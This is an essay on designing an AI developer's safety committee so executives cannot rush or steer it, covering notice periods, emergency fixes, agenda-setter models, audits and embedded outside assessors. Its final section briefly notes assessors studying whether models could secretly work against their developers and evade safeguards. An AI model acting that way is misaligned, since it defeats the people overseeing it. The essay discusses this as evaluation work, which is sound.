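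A former employee also criticised OpenAI for testing intermediate versions of a model, called "checkpoints", and then releasing a later version. OpenAI said the two were nearly identical. Early deadlines for papers make this more common, because staff have to finish testing sooner, when engineers may still be changing the model. A committee that insists on early papers should therefore also ask for a list of all later changes and for the most important tests to be repeated on the final version.

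By autumn 2026 OpenAI had shown that it was willing to miss a launch date. It had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over problems found in testing, and The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that the company had stopped training its most advanced models for a time. OpenAI chose to release GPT-5.6 in phases, partly because its benchmarks could not capture every way people might use the model. If each phase needs its own approval, a committee that is short of time can allow a small release on limited evidence and ask for more evidence before the next phase.

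In his three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson helped draft its *Preparedness Framework* and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. On October 3, 2026, after resigning, he published an essay in The Atlantic called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations and busy airports, with time-consuming planning and several layers of protection.

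Robinson also explained why he had not stayed to change things. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". If so, besides shortening individual reviews, haste may have left the people who knew that the schedule was too tight without time to propose a better one.

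OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models "when we need to slow down". Robinson and the company could both be right, because a company can stop when it sees an alarming result and still leave testers too little time to find one.

None of these accounts shows that an executive deliberately timed papers to a committee's meeting. They describe a general rush in which a launch date reduced the time available first to testers and then to reviewers. In the GPT-4o case, staff told the SAG in advance that its time would be short, which suggests they were not trying to catch it off guard. The reports also don't say how long before a vote the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) gets its papers, which would be one of the most useful things to know about it.

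A committee can set a deadline for papers without proving that management delayed them on purpose. If it suspects deliberate delay, it can record the date staff finished the last test and the date the papers arrived for every package. If good results usually reach members in four days and bad ones in twelve, management should have to explain the difference. There may be an innocent reason, since staff tend to check bad results more carefully.

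### The sale of Trans Union

Directors of ordinary companies have been taken to court over decisions made much more hastily. In September 1980 Jerome Van Gorkom, chairman and chief executive of the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, arranged to sell it to the takeover specialist Jay Pritzker for $55 a share, or about $690 million. Pritzker wanted the board's answer by the evening of Sunday, September 21.

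On the Friday, Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon the next day and told only two colleagues what it was for. He opened the meeting by talking for 20 minutes. Copies of the merger agreement arrived too late for anyone to study, and the directors approved the sale after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening, before he or any other director had read it, at a party he was hosting for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera.

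Shareholders sued and lost at trial, but the Delaware Supreme Court ruled for them on appeal in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* in January 1985. The majority found the directors grossly negligent for deciding so quickly, with no warning of what the meeting was about, when no "crisis or emergency" required it.

The directors were experienced and knew the company well, as they argued, and four of the five outside directors ran companies of their own. But they did not know that Van Gorkom himself had suggested the $55 price to Pritzker, or that he had based it on how much debt a buyer could repay from the company's cash flow rather than on what the company was worth. Trans Union's finance chief told them that $55 was at the beginning of the fair range, and nobody asked him why.

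No one suggested adjourning until later that day or asking Pritzker for an extension. Pritzker's deadline was still about 36 hours away, and the court thought the directors should at least have asked whether the finance department could study the price in that time. In the court's view, late papers did not excuse the directors, who had a duty to notice that they knew too little and to say so.

The judgment concerns company directors' duties to shareholders, so it would not apply directly to an internal review panel of employees. In 1986 Delaware also let companies excuse their directors from paying damages for this kind of carelessness. A committee can still sensibly apply the standard to itself, because a member who gets 400 pages the night before a vote and votes anyway has accepted the timetable.

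*Van Gorkom* isn't evidence of deliberate timing either. The shareholders did not allege fraud or bad faith, and the buyer set the deadline. A 1974 case that the court discusses comes closer. The directors of Signal Companies had a day and a half's notice of a board meeting, and the outside directors had not been told its subject. At the meeting, the board approved a $480 million sale of the company's oil and gas business in "a couple of hours". The court in that case found that the buyer had meant to force a quick decision and that management had in effect sprung the deal on the board. It temporarily blocked the sale, even though Signal needed cash and an energy crisis gave the company a real reason to hurry.

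### Notice periods, complete packages and extra meetings

The simplest remedy is a rule that the committee won't vote until members have had the papers for 14 days. Executives will object that this slows every release, including those that raise no difficult questions. They are partly right, and the resulting delay can be calculated.

This example still assumes monthly meetings, four days for reading and ten days for an answer. It also assumes that staff finish packages at random points in the month and send each one at once. With a three-day minimum, a package waits 3 to 33 days for a meeting, or 18 on average. With a 14-day minimum, it waits 14 to 44 days, or 29 on average.

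| Rule | Average wait if nobody has a long question | Average wait with one ten-day question |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly meetings, at least 3 days' notice | 18 days | 29 days |
| Monthly meetings, at least 14 days' notice | 29 days | 29 days |
| A meeting as soon as members are ready | 4 days | 14 days |

The longer notice period delays the decision by eleven days on average when nobody has a long question. When somebody does, it adds no delay, because under either rule the committee can't decide until the first meeting at least 14 days after the package is ready. Under the three-day rule, though, the committee may first have to hold a meeting at which it publicly puts off the launch.

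Most of the waiting in the first two rows comes from the monthly calendar rather than the reading, so extra meetings, which can be held by video, save the most time. But the Trans Union board's Saturday meeting was also an extra meeting, called by the chief executive. An outside chair should therefore call a safety committee's extra meetings, and only after members confirm that they have read the papers. Directors with other jobs can't attend extra meetings every week, so these will work better for a few important releases than for a stream of small ones.

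A committee could combine the two by making 14 days the normal period and letting the chair shorten it once every member confirms they have no unanswered questions. Executives could request a shorter period but not grant it. This would delay most easy releases only slightly.

Executives could still satisfy a notice rule by sending 350 pages on time and the 50 awkward ones the night before, so the notice period should start only when the package is complete. American drug regulation works roughly this way. The Food and Drug Administration takes up to 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review, and can refuse one that isn't. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the agency's ten-month target for a standard review begins only after those 60 days.

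At an AI developer, the committee's secretary could check the package against a fixed list of contents and have two working days to report anything missing. The secretary should have to list every gap in a single report. Otherwise, the committee could put off a hard decision by reporting gaps one at a time, which would abuse the timetable as much as sending papers late.

New results will sometimes arrive after the clock has started. If each of them restarted the full 14 days, staff would have a good reason to stop testing as soon as they had sent the package. It would be better to require them to pass on every new result the same day, and to let the chair add only as many days as members need to consider it. (The drug regulator can extend its target by three months for a major addition, but does not start again from the beginning.)

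A notice period on its own could make the testing worse. Suppose a launch is planned for June 30 and the committee votes on June 26. With two weeks' notice, the complete package is due on June 12. If staff need three weeks to test the model and then five days to write the package, testing has to start on May 17. If training ends two weeks late, on May 31, and nobody moves the launch or the meeting, the testers have only one week. The members still get two weeks to read the report, but it covers much less testing.

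The committee needs a minimum time for testing as well as for reading, and the launch date has to move when training runs late. A date is easier to move if nobody has announced it. If the company waits for the vote before telling customers or sending invitations to the launch party, the committee will find it less awkward to ask questions.

The committee should have a deadline too, perhaps to vote within 30 days of receiving a complete package. Without one, executives could fairly complain that the committee can hold up their work indefinitely by not meeting. But a missed deadline should not count as approval of the release, because that would give executives a reason to send the most difficult packages when members are on holiday. Instead, the committee should have to explain the delay in writing to the full board.

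### Fixes that cannot wait

Some changes are too urgent for these deadlines. If users discover that a released model will explain how to disable a hospital's computers, the company should act without waiting 14 days for the committee to read the papers.

The company usually doesn't need approval for its first response, such as withdrawing the model, switching off a tool or blocking an account, because these steps reduce what people can do with the model. Executives should be free to take them at once and tell the committee afterwards. The notice period should apply to making a model more capable or more widely available, not less.

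The difficult case is a repair that is itself a new model. Engineers may have retrained the model over the weekend to refuse the dangerous request, but not had time to find out what else the retraining changed. Going back to an older version is often safer, but that version may have the same fault, and switching the service off could harm people who depend on it.

A committee needs an emergency route for this case. American research ethics committees have one. In a life-threatening emergency, a doctor may use an experimental treatment without the committee's prior approval, but must report the use within five working days. The committee must review any later use of the treatment at the same institution.

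A safety committee could adopt similar terms:

1. The chair or a named deputy approves the change by telephone, after hearing what staff have tested and what they haven't. If neither answers within two hours, an executive may go ahead alone for 48 hours.
2. The company sends the committee a complete package within five days.
3. The committee votes within 21 days of the change, which leaves time for one round of questions.
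4. If there is no approval by then, the company withdraws the new version.

The automatic withdrawal is the important part. Without it, the company would have the model it wanted and little reason to finish the papers.

The rules also need to define an emergency, and the test should be whether waiting would harm people. A rival's launch doesn't qualify. The company may lose customers by waiting, but executives can plan for competition by starting the review sooner. If they could use the emergency route whenever a competitor released something, they would rarely have to use the ordinary one.

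A later review helps only if the committee can still change the outcome. Trans Union's directors met again on October 8, 1980, and approved amendments to the merger agreement without seeing them. The written amendments, which followed two days later, differed considerably from what Van Gorkom had described and made it harder for the company to leave the deal. Justice Horsey, writing for the majority, held that the board's attempts to repair its first decision had failed.

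If a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can withdraw it within hours, so a mistaken emergency approval does limited damage. The developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so a downloadable model should never be released through the emergency route, even when the new version fixes a serious fault in the old one.

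## Deciding who sets the agenda and what question is put to the vote

A safety committee that knows about a launch and has had two weeks to read an honest evidence package may still get much less testing than it wants, because it votes on a proposal that executives wrote. If its only alternative is worse, it will approve the proposal.

### The agenda-setter model

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) explains this problem using American votes on local budgets. School officials propose a budget, and residents can accept or reject it but can't choose a different one. If they reject it, the law sets a fallback, perhaps last year's spending or no spending at all. Residents who want a moderate budget will accept a large one if the alternative is no schools, so the worse the fallback, the more the officials can ask for.

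The same reasoning applies to testing time. Management wants to launch with no further testing, and the committee wants eight more weeks. The committee judges every outcome by its distance from eight weeks, so it dislikes a delay of eleven weeks as much as one of five. A long delay might keep a useful model from people or send customers to a less careful rival. If the committee is indifferent, it approves the proposal.

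Suppose the committee wants an 8-week delay. If refusing management's offer means a 12-week delay, the committee will accept anything from 4 to 12 weeks, so management offers 4. If refusing means a 16-week delay, the committee will accept a launch with no further testing, because 0 and 16 weeks are equally far from 8. For any fallback of r weeks between 8 and 16, management offers 16 − r.

| Delay if the committee refuses | Offers the committee would accept | Management's offer |
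|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 16 weeks | 0 weeks |
| 6 weeks | 6 to 10 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 12 weeks | 4 to 12 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 14 weeks | 2 to 14 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 16 weeks | 0 to 16 weeks | 0 weeks |

A committee whose refusal would delay the launch by 16 weeks gets no more testing done than one that can't delay it at all. Executives don't need to threaten anyone to get this result, because both sides can work out what would follow from a refusal.

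The committee can even gain by giving up part of its veto. If the company's rules let management launch without approval after six more weeks of testing, the committee gets six weeks of testing, compared with four under a veto with a 12-week fallback. Romer and Rosenthal found the same "seemingly perverse and paradoxical result" for taxes. Residents may be better off if officials can raise some tax without a vote, because the officials can no longer threaten them with a loss of all services. A safety committee should accept such a rule only for disputes about how long to test, and keep its full veto for cases where the tests find something dangerous.

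In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law sets the fallback and officials can't change it, but executives at an AI developer often can change theirs. They can make the consequences of refusal worse by announcing a launch date, promising the model to a large customer or scheduling the shutdown of the old one. They also usually supply the estimate of those consequences. If the true delay is 9 weeks and the committee knows it, management has to offer 7 weeks of testing, but it need not offer any if the committee believes the delay is 16 weeks. Every proposal should therefore state what will happen if the committee refuses, who made the estimate, and what management could do to shorten the delay.

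The model also assumes that the agenda setter knows exactly what the voters want, and a committee can benefit when it doesn't. Suppose the fallback is again 12 weeks, and management thinks the committee is equally likely to want eight weeks or nine. A committee that wanted nine would reject any offer below six. An offer of four weeks would therefore pass half the time and lead to a 12-week delay the other half, for an average of eight weeks. An offer of six would always pass, so management offers six, and a committee that wanted eight gets two more weeks than if management had known its preference. Members can publish the standard of evidence they will apply, but they should be careful about telling executives informally how little testing they would accept.

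### Amendments and conditional approval

Most of management's advantage disappears if the committee can change the proposal. If management proposes a four-week delay, the committee can change it to eight weeks and approve it. Executives could withdraw the proposal, but if that leads to the same 12-week delay, they will prefer to launch after eight weeks. The committee also gets eight weeks if the fallback is 16 or 20 weeks, so it no longer matters how drastic the fallback is.

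Conditional approval has a similar effect. The committee might approve the launch provided that the company first does eight weeks of testing, or limits the first release to certain customers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already lets its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommend such conditions. The group can recommend a release, ask for more evaluation of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other release conditions or stronger safeguards. OpenAI expects the group to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

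Leadership can ignore the SAG's conditions, but it has less freedom with the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can demand mitigations, or with the full board, which under the framework may "mandate a revised course of action". Formally, then, neither body has to choose between the launch as planned and no launch, but members can only ask for alternatives they know about. An outside director may not know whether engineers could release the model without internet access, or to 500 customers instead of everyone. Management should therefore have to describe at least one workable alternative to its preferred plan, with a fair estimate of the cost.

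A vague condition, such as "continue to strengthen monitoring", gives nobody a way to tell whether the company has met it. A condition that falls due after a full launch is also weak, because customers will be using the model by then and withdrawing it would hurt them. A better one might read:

"The model goes to 500 approved customers on June 1. Before wider release, outside testers must confirm that 3,000 attempts to defeat its safeguards have all failed. If they have not confirmed this by July 15, access ends."

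Members who want to avoid a confrontation may also attach conditions to a model they should have rejected. If nobody can say what result would make the model safe enough, the committee has no sensible condition to set.

### Information items, small steps and bundles

An agenda setter can also avoid a vote by listing a decision "for information". *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) describes a company that had to replace a major strategic partner. The chief executive told the board about the negotiations as they went along, then chose the new partner and reported the choice as an update. Two meetings later the board voted, but only on the legal papers. A safety committee could similarly hear that a partner has begun using a model, and later vote only on the contract. The agenda should mark each item as a decision or an update, and any member should be able to turn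 an update into a decision.

Executives can also stop reporting on a subject. At another company in the study, the operating figures became so bad that the chief executive stopped giving them to the board. If a safety committee makes test results and incidents permanent agenda items that only the committee can remove, members will at least notice a missing report.

Management can get approval for a plan the committee would have refused as a whole by splitting it into steps. Suppose members score the extra risk of each proposal and refuse anything above 5 points. A public launch that adds 12 points would fail. If management asks first for staff use, then for a trial with 1,000 customers and finally for general release, and each step adds 4 points, all three pass. The committee should still allow small steps, which are often safer than a single large one because the company learns from each.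 But it should see the whole plan at the first step and apply its limit to the running total.

*Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) also considers how an agenda setter can exploit a series of elections. If the committee rejects a launch in March, executives might submit it again in April, when a sceptical member is away. The committee can prevent this by requiring new evidence or a material change before it reconsiders a rejected proposal.

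The order of items matters too. If a three-hour meeting begins with eleven routine items of 15 minutes each, only 15 minutes remain to discuss the launch. This can happen without anyone planning it, for example if the secretary lists items in the order the papers arrived. The chair can avoid it by taking the most important decision first.

Finally, executives can combine an unpopular item with a popular one. Suppose the committee values a new monitoring system at +3 and a launch at −2. If a single proposal contains both, the committee gains 1 by approving it. With separate votes, it could approve the monitoring, refuse the launch and gain 3. Boards often save time by approving a list of routine items in a single vote, which is harmless if any member can remove an item from the list without giving a reason. If a launch does depend on the monitoring system, the committee can approve the system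 first and decide on the launch when it is working.

### What board minutes reveal about dissent

Researchers rarely get to see how boards vote. For a 2013 study in the Journal of Financial Economics, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach obtained the full minutes of 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings at eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. The minutes covered one year at each company between 2007 and 2009 and ran to 4,758 pages. Schwartz-Ziv coded the 2,459 updates and decisions by hand.

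In the working paper, boards had only one option before them in 99% of decisions. They asked for more information or a further update on 8% of issues, with a range from 1% at one company to 21% at another. They voted against the chief executive's proposal 0.9% of the time and departed from it partly another 1.5%, which makes about one decision in forty. (The abstract says that boards disagreed with the chief executive 3.3% of the time, but in the body of the paper this is the share of votes that were not unanimous.)

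The agenda-setter model gives a reason for caution before calling these directors a rubber stamp. In the model, the committee approves every proposal, whether or not it gets what it wants. If refusal would mean eight weeks, management offers eight, which is what the committee wants. If refusal would mean 16 weeks, management offers none, and the committee still approves. A refusal happens only if management misjudges what the committee will accept, so the number of refusals is a poor measure of the committee's influence.

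Directors can also influence a decision before they vote. In the minutes, they often disagreed during the discussion, and those in the minority then voted with everyone else. In 63% of meetings, the boards requested information, took an initiative of their own, or cast a vote that departed from the chief executive's proposal.

Two boards in the study considered similar, expensive early retirement plans. One accepted a total cost without hearing what the chief executive had included in it. The other had a detailed breakdown but still asked which employees would qualify and what kinds of staff would replace them, and it approved the plan only after getting answers at the next meeting. A count of votes would not show that the second board examined its plan much more carefully.

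Agreement can also result from pressure. Two other boards wanted large cuts in the annual budget. One made its chief executive prepare a new budget. At the other, the chief executive replied that he regarded the board's interference as close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved his original figures. In the model's terms, he had made the fallback much worse. The directors had expected that rejecting his budget would lead to a smaller one, but now they might lose their chief executive if they rejected it.

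The percentages are a poor guide to how often an AI safety committee should object. The companies were unusual in that ministers appointed their directors, who earned between $185 and $350 a meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with stronger financial incentives to be more active. The minutes also omit private conversations, in which a chief executive may drop a proposal that directors dislike.

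A committee could measure its influence better by keeping management's first version of each proposal and comparing it with what the committee approved. If executives first proposed two weeks of testing and the committee unanimously approved six, the committee had some influence. Executives who knew about the measure could easily manipulate it by starting with a proposal they didn't expect to pass. But it would include cases where the SSC's requests for data delayed a model, which a count of formal refusals leaves out.

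### What OpenAI has published about the SSC's agenda

In 2024 OpenAI gave the SSC briefings on major releases and the power to delay them, but left open whether a launch has to wait for a vote or goes ahead unless the committee objects. If it has to wait, an undecided or badly informed committee holds up the launch by doing nothing; otherwise, doing nothing lets the launch go ahead. The "effective approval right" in the later California memorandum suggests that launches have to wait, but a member should make sure the company's launch procedure works this way.

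The SSC can raise some subjects by requiring reports from leadership, but it appears to have less control over changes to the rules. In 2024 OpenAI expected the committee to approve a new integrated safety framework. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the SAG, the general counsel, several other senior managers and executive leadership among those who may propose updates to it, but not the SSC. OpenAI will present material updates to the committee "for oversight", which is weaker than asking for its approval.

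The two frameworks are different documents, so OpenAI hasn't necessarily withdrawn a power it promised. The SSC could presumably also use its general powers to object to a change. But whoever proposes changes to the rules can influence many later decisions, including how much risk the company will accept, so the SSC should ask for the right to propose changes itself.

According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The review covers both the model and its safeguards. The SAG may check the decisions at each stage, and the SSC oversees them.

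Overseeing these decisions could mean voting before each one or hearing about it afterwards. The difference matters well before public release. Once staff use a model for their ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal systems, and OpenAI treats this as a large change in risk. If the SSC's first vote is on public release, the model may already have been working inside the company for weeks. Staff may also have come to rely on it, which would make the release harder to refuse.

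The SAG has some control over its own agenda. It decides whether the *Preparedness Framework* covers a model when this is unclear, and its chair makes the group's final decisions when needed. A cautious chair could bring in an unclear case that executives would have left out, but perhaps only until leadership, which chooses the chair, appoints someone else.

OpenAI doesn't specify in any of these documents who calls the SSC's meetings or who may add an item to its agenda. The rules may be in the committee's charter, the company's agreements with the state attorneys general, or the revised *Preparedness Framework* that Constantin reported in August. A member who can't find them should ask for them in writing. If an executive's office has always arranged the meetings, members may not discover that they have no right to call one until they urgently need to.

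### Comparing the remedies

One way to reduce management's control of the agenda is to give an outside chair the power to approve the items, their order and the wording of each question. The chair could then ask members whether they want eight weeks of testing, instead of waiting for management to offer it.

Evidence from the Israeli companies suggests that an independent chair isn't enough. The law barred their chief executives from chairing the board or serving as directors, but they attended almost every meeting, and boards still usually had only one option to consider. All the companies followed this law, so we can't tell from the study whether boards would have done worse without it. Staff who report to the chief executive will write most proposals even if the chair approves the agenda. An outside chair also has limited time and may not know what is missing. A secretary who works for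 the committee could help by asking staff for alternatives before each meeting.

The second remedy is to let any member or the head of safety add an agenda item, which makes the committee less dependent on the chair. They would send the item directly to the secretary, and the chair could schedule it but not remove it. OpenAI already has a similar rule for publicising incidents. According to 日本時事新聞, any employee can propose an incident for disclosure, and if people disagree, the SAG decides.

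A head of safety who reports to executives may hesitate to use this right against them. It would be easier if every agenda had a place for an item from the head of safety, so that adding one was routine. If members added too many items, the committee could limit each to one per meeting, except in emergencies.

Meeting without executives addresses the kind of pressure that the chief executive exerted over his budget. The first version of the SSC could not have done this with all its members present, because they included Altman, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and head of security Matt Knight (Carrier Management, 2024). A committee of outside directors can spend part of every meeting alone, so that executives don't take it as a sign of distrust, and should do so before the vote. But members may repeat each other's mistakes if nobody in the room knows the model well, so they should be able to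 call in a tester or an executive to answer a question and then continue alone.

Private sessions make it easier to object but don't give members more options, and directors don't always want more. The board of one Israeli company faced a choice between two sets of assumptions that would greatly change the financial reports. The directors refused to choose and told the people involved to agree on one set. They chose only after the dispute had gone on for several months. Directors elsewhere in the study did ask for alternatives, but usually wanted to know which one management preferred. A safety committee can reasonably want to know this too, as long as it can vote for a different option.

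If a committee can get only one change to its rules, it should probably ask for the right to amend proposals and approve them with conditions. Members who want eight weeks of testing could immediately make that a condition of approval, whereas an outside chair may be busy and a private session may not produce a better idea. The main limitation is that this right applies only to proposals that reach the committee, so the right to add agenda items should come next.

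## Getting information that does not pass through management

A committee member can add an issue to the agenda only after learning that it exists. If executives are the committee's only source of information, members depend on them for that too. The committee therefore needs information that does not pass through the executives it oversees. It can get this from private meetings with safety staff, experts it appoints, internal audit, outside assessors and confidential reporting, though executives can interfere with some of these more easily than others.

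### Facebook's cross-check system

Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed posts on Facebook and Instagram, is independent of the company in most ways. It has its own staff, a separate trust funds it, and Meta has promised to obey its rulings on individual posts. But the board gets most of its information about how moderation works from Meta.

In 2021, while reviewing Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook, the board asked whether his account had gone through ordinary moderation. Facebook mentioned cross-check, a system that gave some prominent users' posts an extra review before removal, only after the board asked this. Facebook later said it used the system for "a small number of decisions". That September, The Wall Street Journal, using documents from former employee Frances Haugen, reported that cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020.

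In a transparency report the next month, the board said that Facebook had "not been fully forthcoming on cross-check". Facebook explained that the number was small compared with all its moderation decisions, but accepted that the phrase could mislead.

According to the same report, Facebook had fully answered 130 (83%) of the board's 156 questions about its early cases, partly answered 12 and declined to answer 14. But the board could only ask about things it had heard of. After the newspaper revealed how large the system was, the board asked for internal documents about it and Facebook agreed to provide them.

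### The independent statistician in a clinical trial

Large drug trials avoid this dependence by giving the interim results to a committee and keeping them from the company. The usual arrangement, which the American Food and Drug Administration recommended in 2006 guidance, works like this:

1. Neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo. The company doesn't know either.
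2. A statistician from outside the company has the list of who is taking what. The statistician combines it with the medical data and writes a confidential report.
3. The data monitoring committee, made up of outside doctors and statisticians, discusses recruitment and data quality with the company. It then meets alone with the statistician to look at the results.
4. The committee recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial, normally without telling the company the figures.

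The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that many doctors already prescribed to heart attack survivors. In April 1989 its monitoring committee recommended stopping two of them. Figures published that August showed that 56 of 730 patients taking those drugs had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo (3.0%), the opposite of what most doctors would have expected.

An AI developer has to give its engineers test results so that they can improve the model. The testing software could send a copy of every result to an analyst who works for the safety committee at the same time. The analyst would then learn about retests without anyone having to decide whether to mention them.

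This would still leave management choosing the tests. A trial's protocol fixes in advance what the researchers will measure, while a developer may invent new tests every month. A constant supply of results also produces false alarms. If a trial committee looks at the growing data five times, and each look has a 5% chance of showing an effect that isn't there, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%, which is lower than it would be with five separate sets of data because each look includes the earlier data. Trial statisticians therefore demand stronger evidence at the early looks, and a safety committee with a live feed would need a similar rule.

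### What each channel can reveal

Private meetings with safety staff are the easiest channel to use, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) already has regular contact with OpenAI's safety and security teams. How much members learn depends heavily on who chooses the staff they meet. Suppose 60 people worked on the invented release and six of them know about the retest with fourteen break-ins. If members talk to five people picked at random, the chance that at least one of them knows is about 42%, and with 15 people it rises to about 84%. If only one person knows, five randomly chosen people will include that person about 8% of the time. If management picks the five, members may never meet that person.

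Committee members will learn more if they ask to speak with the people who ran the tests. They can also ask everyone the same question, such as which result each person was surprised not to find in the evidence package, because someone who would never volunteer a criticism may still answer a routine question.

Experts appointed by the committee are better at finding weak tests. American law already lets the audit committees of listed companies hire their own lawyers and advisers, and requires the company to pay them what the committee thinks appropriate. A safety committee could ask for the same power in its charter. Its experts would still need the company to give them access to its systems.

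| Channel | Best at revealing | Who controls access | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private meetings with staff | Doubts that the written papers left out | The committee, if it picks the people | Staff keep quiet, or nobody in the room knows |
| Appointed experts | Weak tests and overconfident conclusions | The committee picks the expert and the company opens the systems | The expert sees only what the company shows |
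| Internal audit | Procedures that staff don't follow, such as launches without a review | The chief auditor, under a plan the board approves | Auditors depend on management for their careers, or arrive after the release |
| Outside assessors | Behaviour that the company's own tests miss | The company, by contract | The scope is too narrow to answer the question |
| Confidential reporting | Deliberate concealment, and facts that few people know | The employee who reports | Fear, or a company team that doesn't pass the report on |

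### Internal audit

Internal auditors are employees or contractors who check whether a company's controls work, and they report directly to its board. Banks and listed companies generally have them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out four choices for an AI developer that wants internal auditors.

The committee first has to decide what the auditors will examine. They could check the model, for example whether a test of dangerous capabilities reflects what the model can do. They could check the systems around it, such as access controls, logging and incident response. Or they could check governance, which includes release gates, escalation, overrides and the safety committee itself. Gomez and colleagues think audits of the model give the most direct evidence about danger, but also cost the most, go out of date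 fastest and delay releases most. Governance audits are cheap and stay valid longest.

A committee worried about what management tells it should probably start with a governance audit, for instance by comparing the company's deployments with its reviews. But such an audit can find that every approval was signed for a model that nobody tested properly. That is a reason to combine it with audits at other levels, although doing so costs more in total.

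An in-house audit team exposes fewer secrets than an outside firm but has more trouble showing that it is independent. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed approach in which a chief auditor inside the company brings in outside specialists. The chief auditor could then see the most sensitive material and give each specialist only what their task requires.

Audits can be annual, half-yearly, quarterly, continuous or in response to an event. The paper quotes an estimate that a major model appears about every 110 days, so about three would be released between annual audits. Gomez and colleagues recommend different frequencies for different subjects. For example, a company might check its escalation rules once a year and its launch records continuously.

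The last choice is access, and the paper describes four kinds of information:

- structural, such as policies and organisation charts
- procedural, such as internal reports and descriptions of controls
- operational, such as staff interviews, incident records and the output of internal tests
- technical, such as logs, code and monitoring systems.

An auditor with only structural and procedural information could learn that the company has a rule about reporting retests, but would need the test output, the logs or a conversation with the engineer to discover the unreported retest. Companies will worry, with some justification, about the security of this access. They can limit the risk by giving auditors different levels of access, making them work in a secure room, or restricting how long they can look and how much they can retrieve.

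The paper offers a design but doesn't test how well such a design works at an AI developer. It describes internal audit as "a management function", which is the main reason to doubt that internal audit is an independent channel. A safety committee can reduce this doubt by approving the audit plan and insisting that management can't appoint or dismiss the chief auditor on its own.

European rules already push developers in this direction. As Gomez and colleagues explain, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to make someone responsible for checking how well they manage systemic risks. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body.

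Few companies had promised much of this in their published safety rules by the end of 2025. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk governance was 20%, although a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 75%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail.

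The weaker frameworks included no auditor or risk officer with a duty to report bad news to the board, and they often left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies had written down, so a developer could have had an auditor without mentioning it. Several companies have since revised their rules.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company as "embedded assessors".

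| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
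| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety cases |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's statement that assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. He welcomes the programme and praises the choice of partners, but doesn't think it meets Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. If so, Goodfire's information might be excellent, but the SSC would have less reason to treat it as independent.

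Critics have focused on conversations with staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

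Because of that contact rule, an employee can't tell the SSC something in confidence through Apollo. The assessors may discover how a model behaves, but they would have difficulty finding out what an executive told someone to leave out.

Under the terms described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the report, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell the public about the limits on its work.

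These terms are better than some earlier ones. When METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication (METR 2026). METR was able to say more about the editing in an earlier exercise with four companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. A safety committee should ask every assessor for a statement like that.

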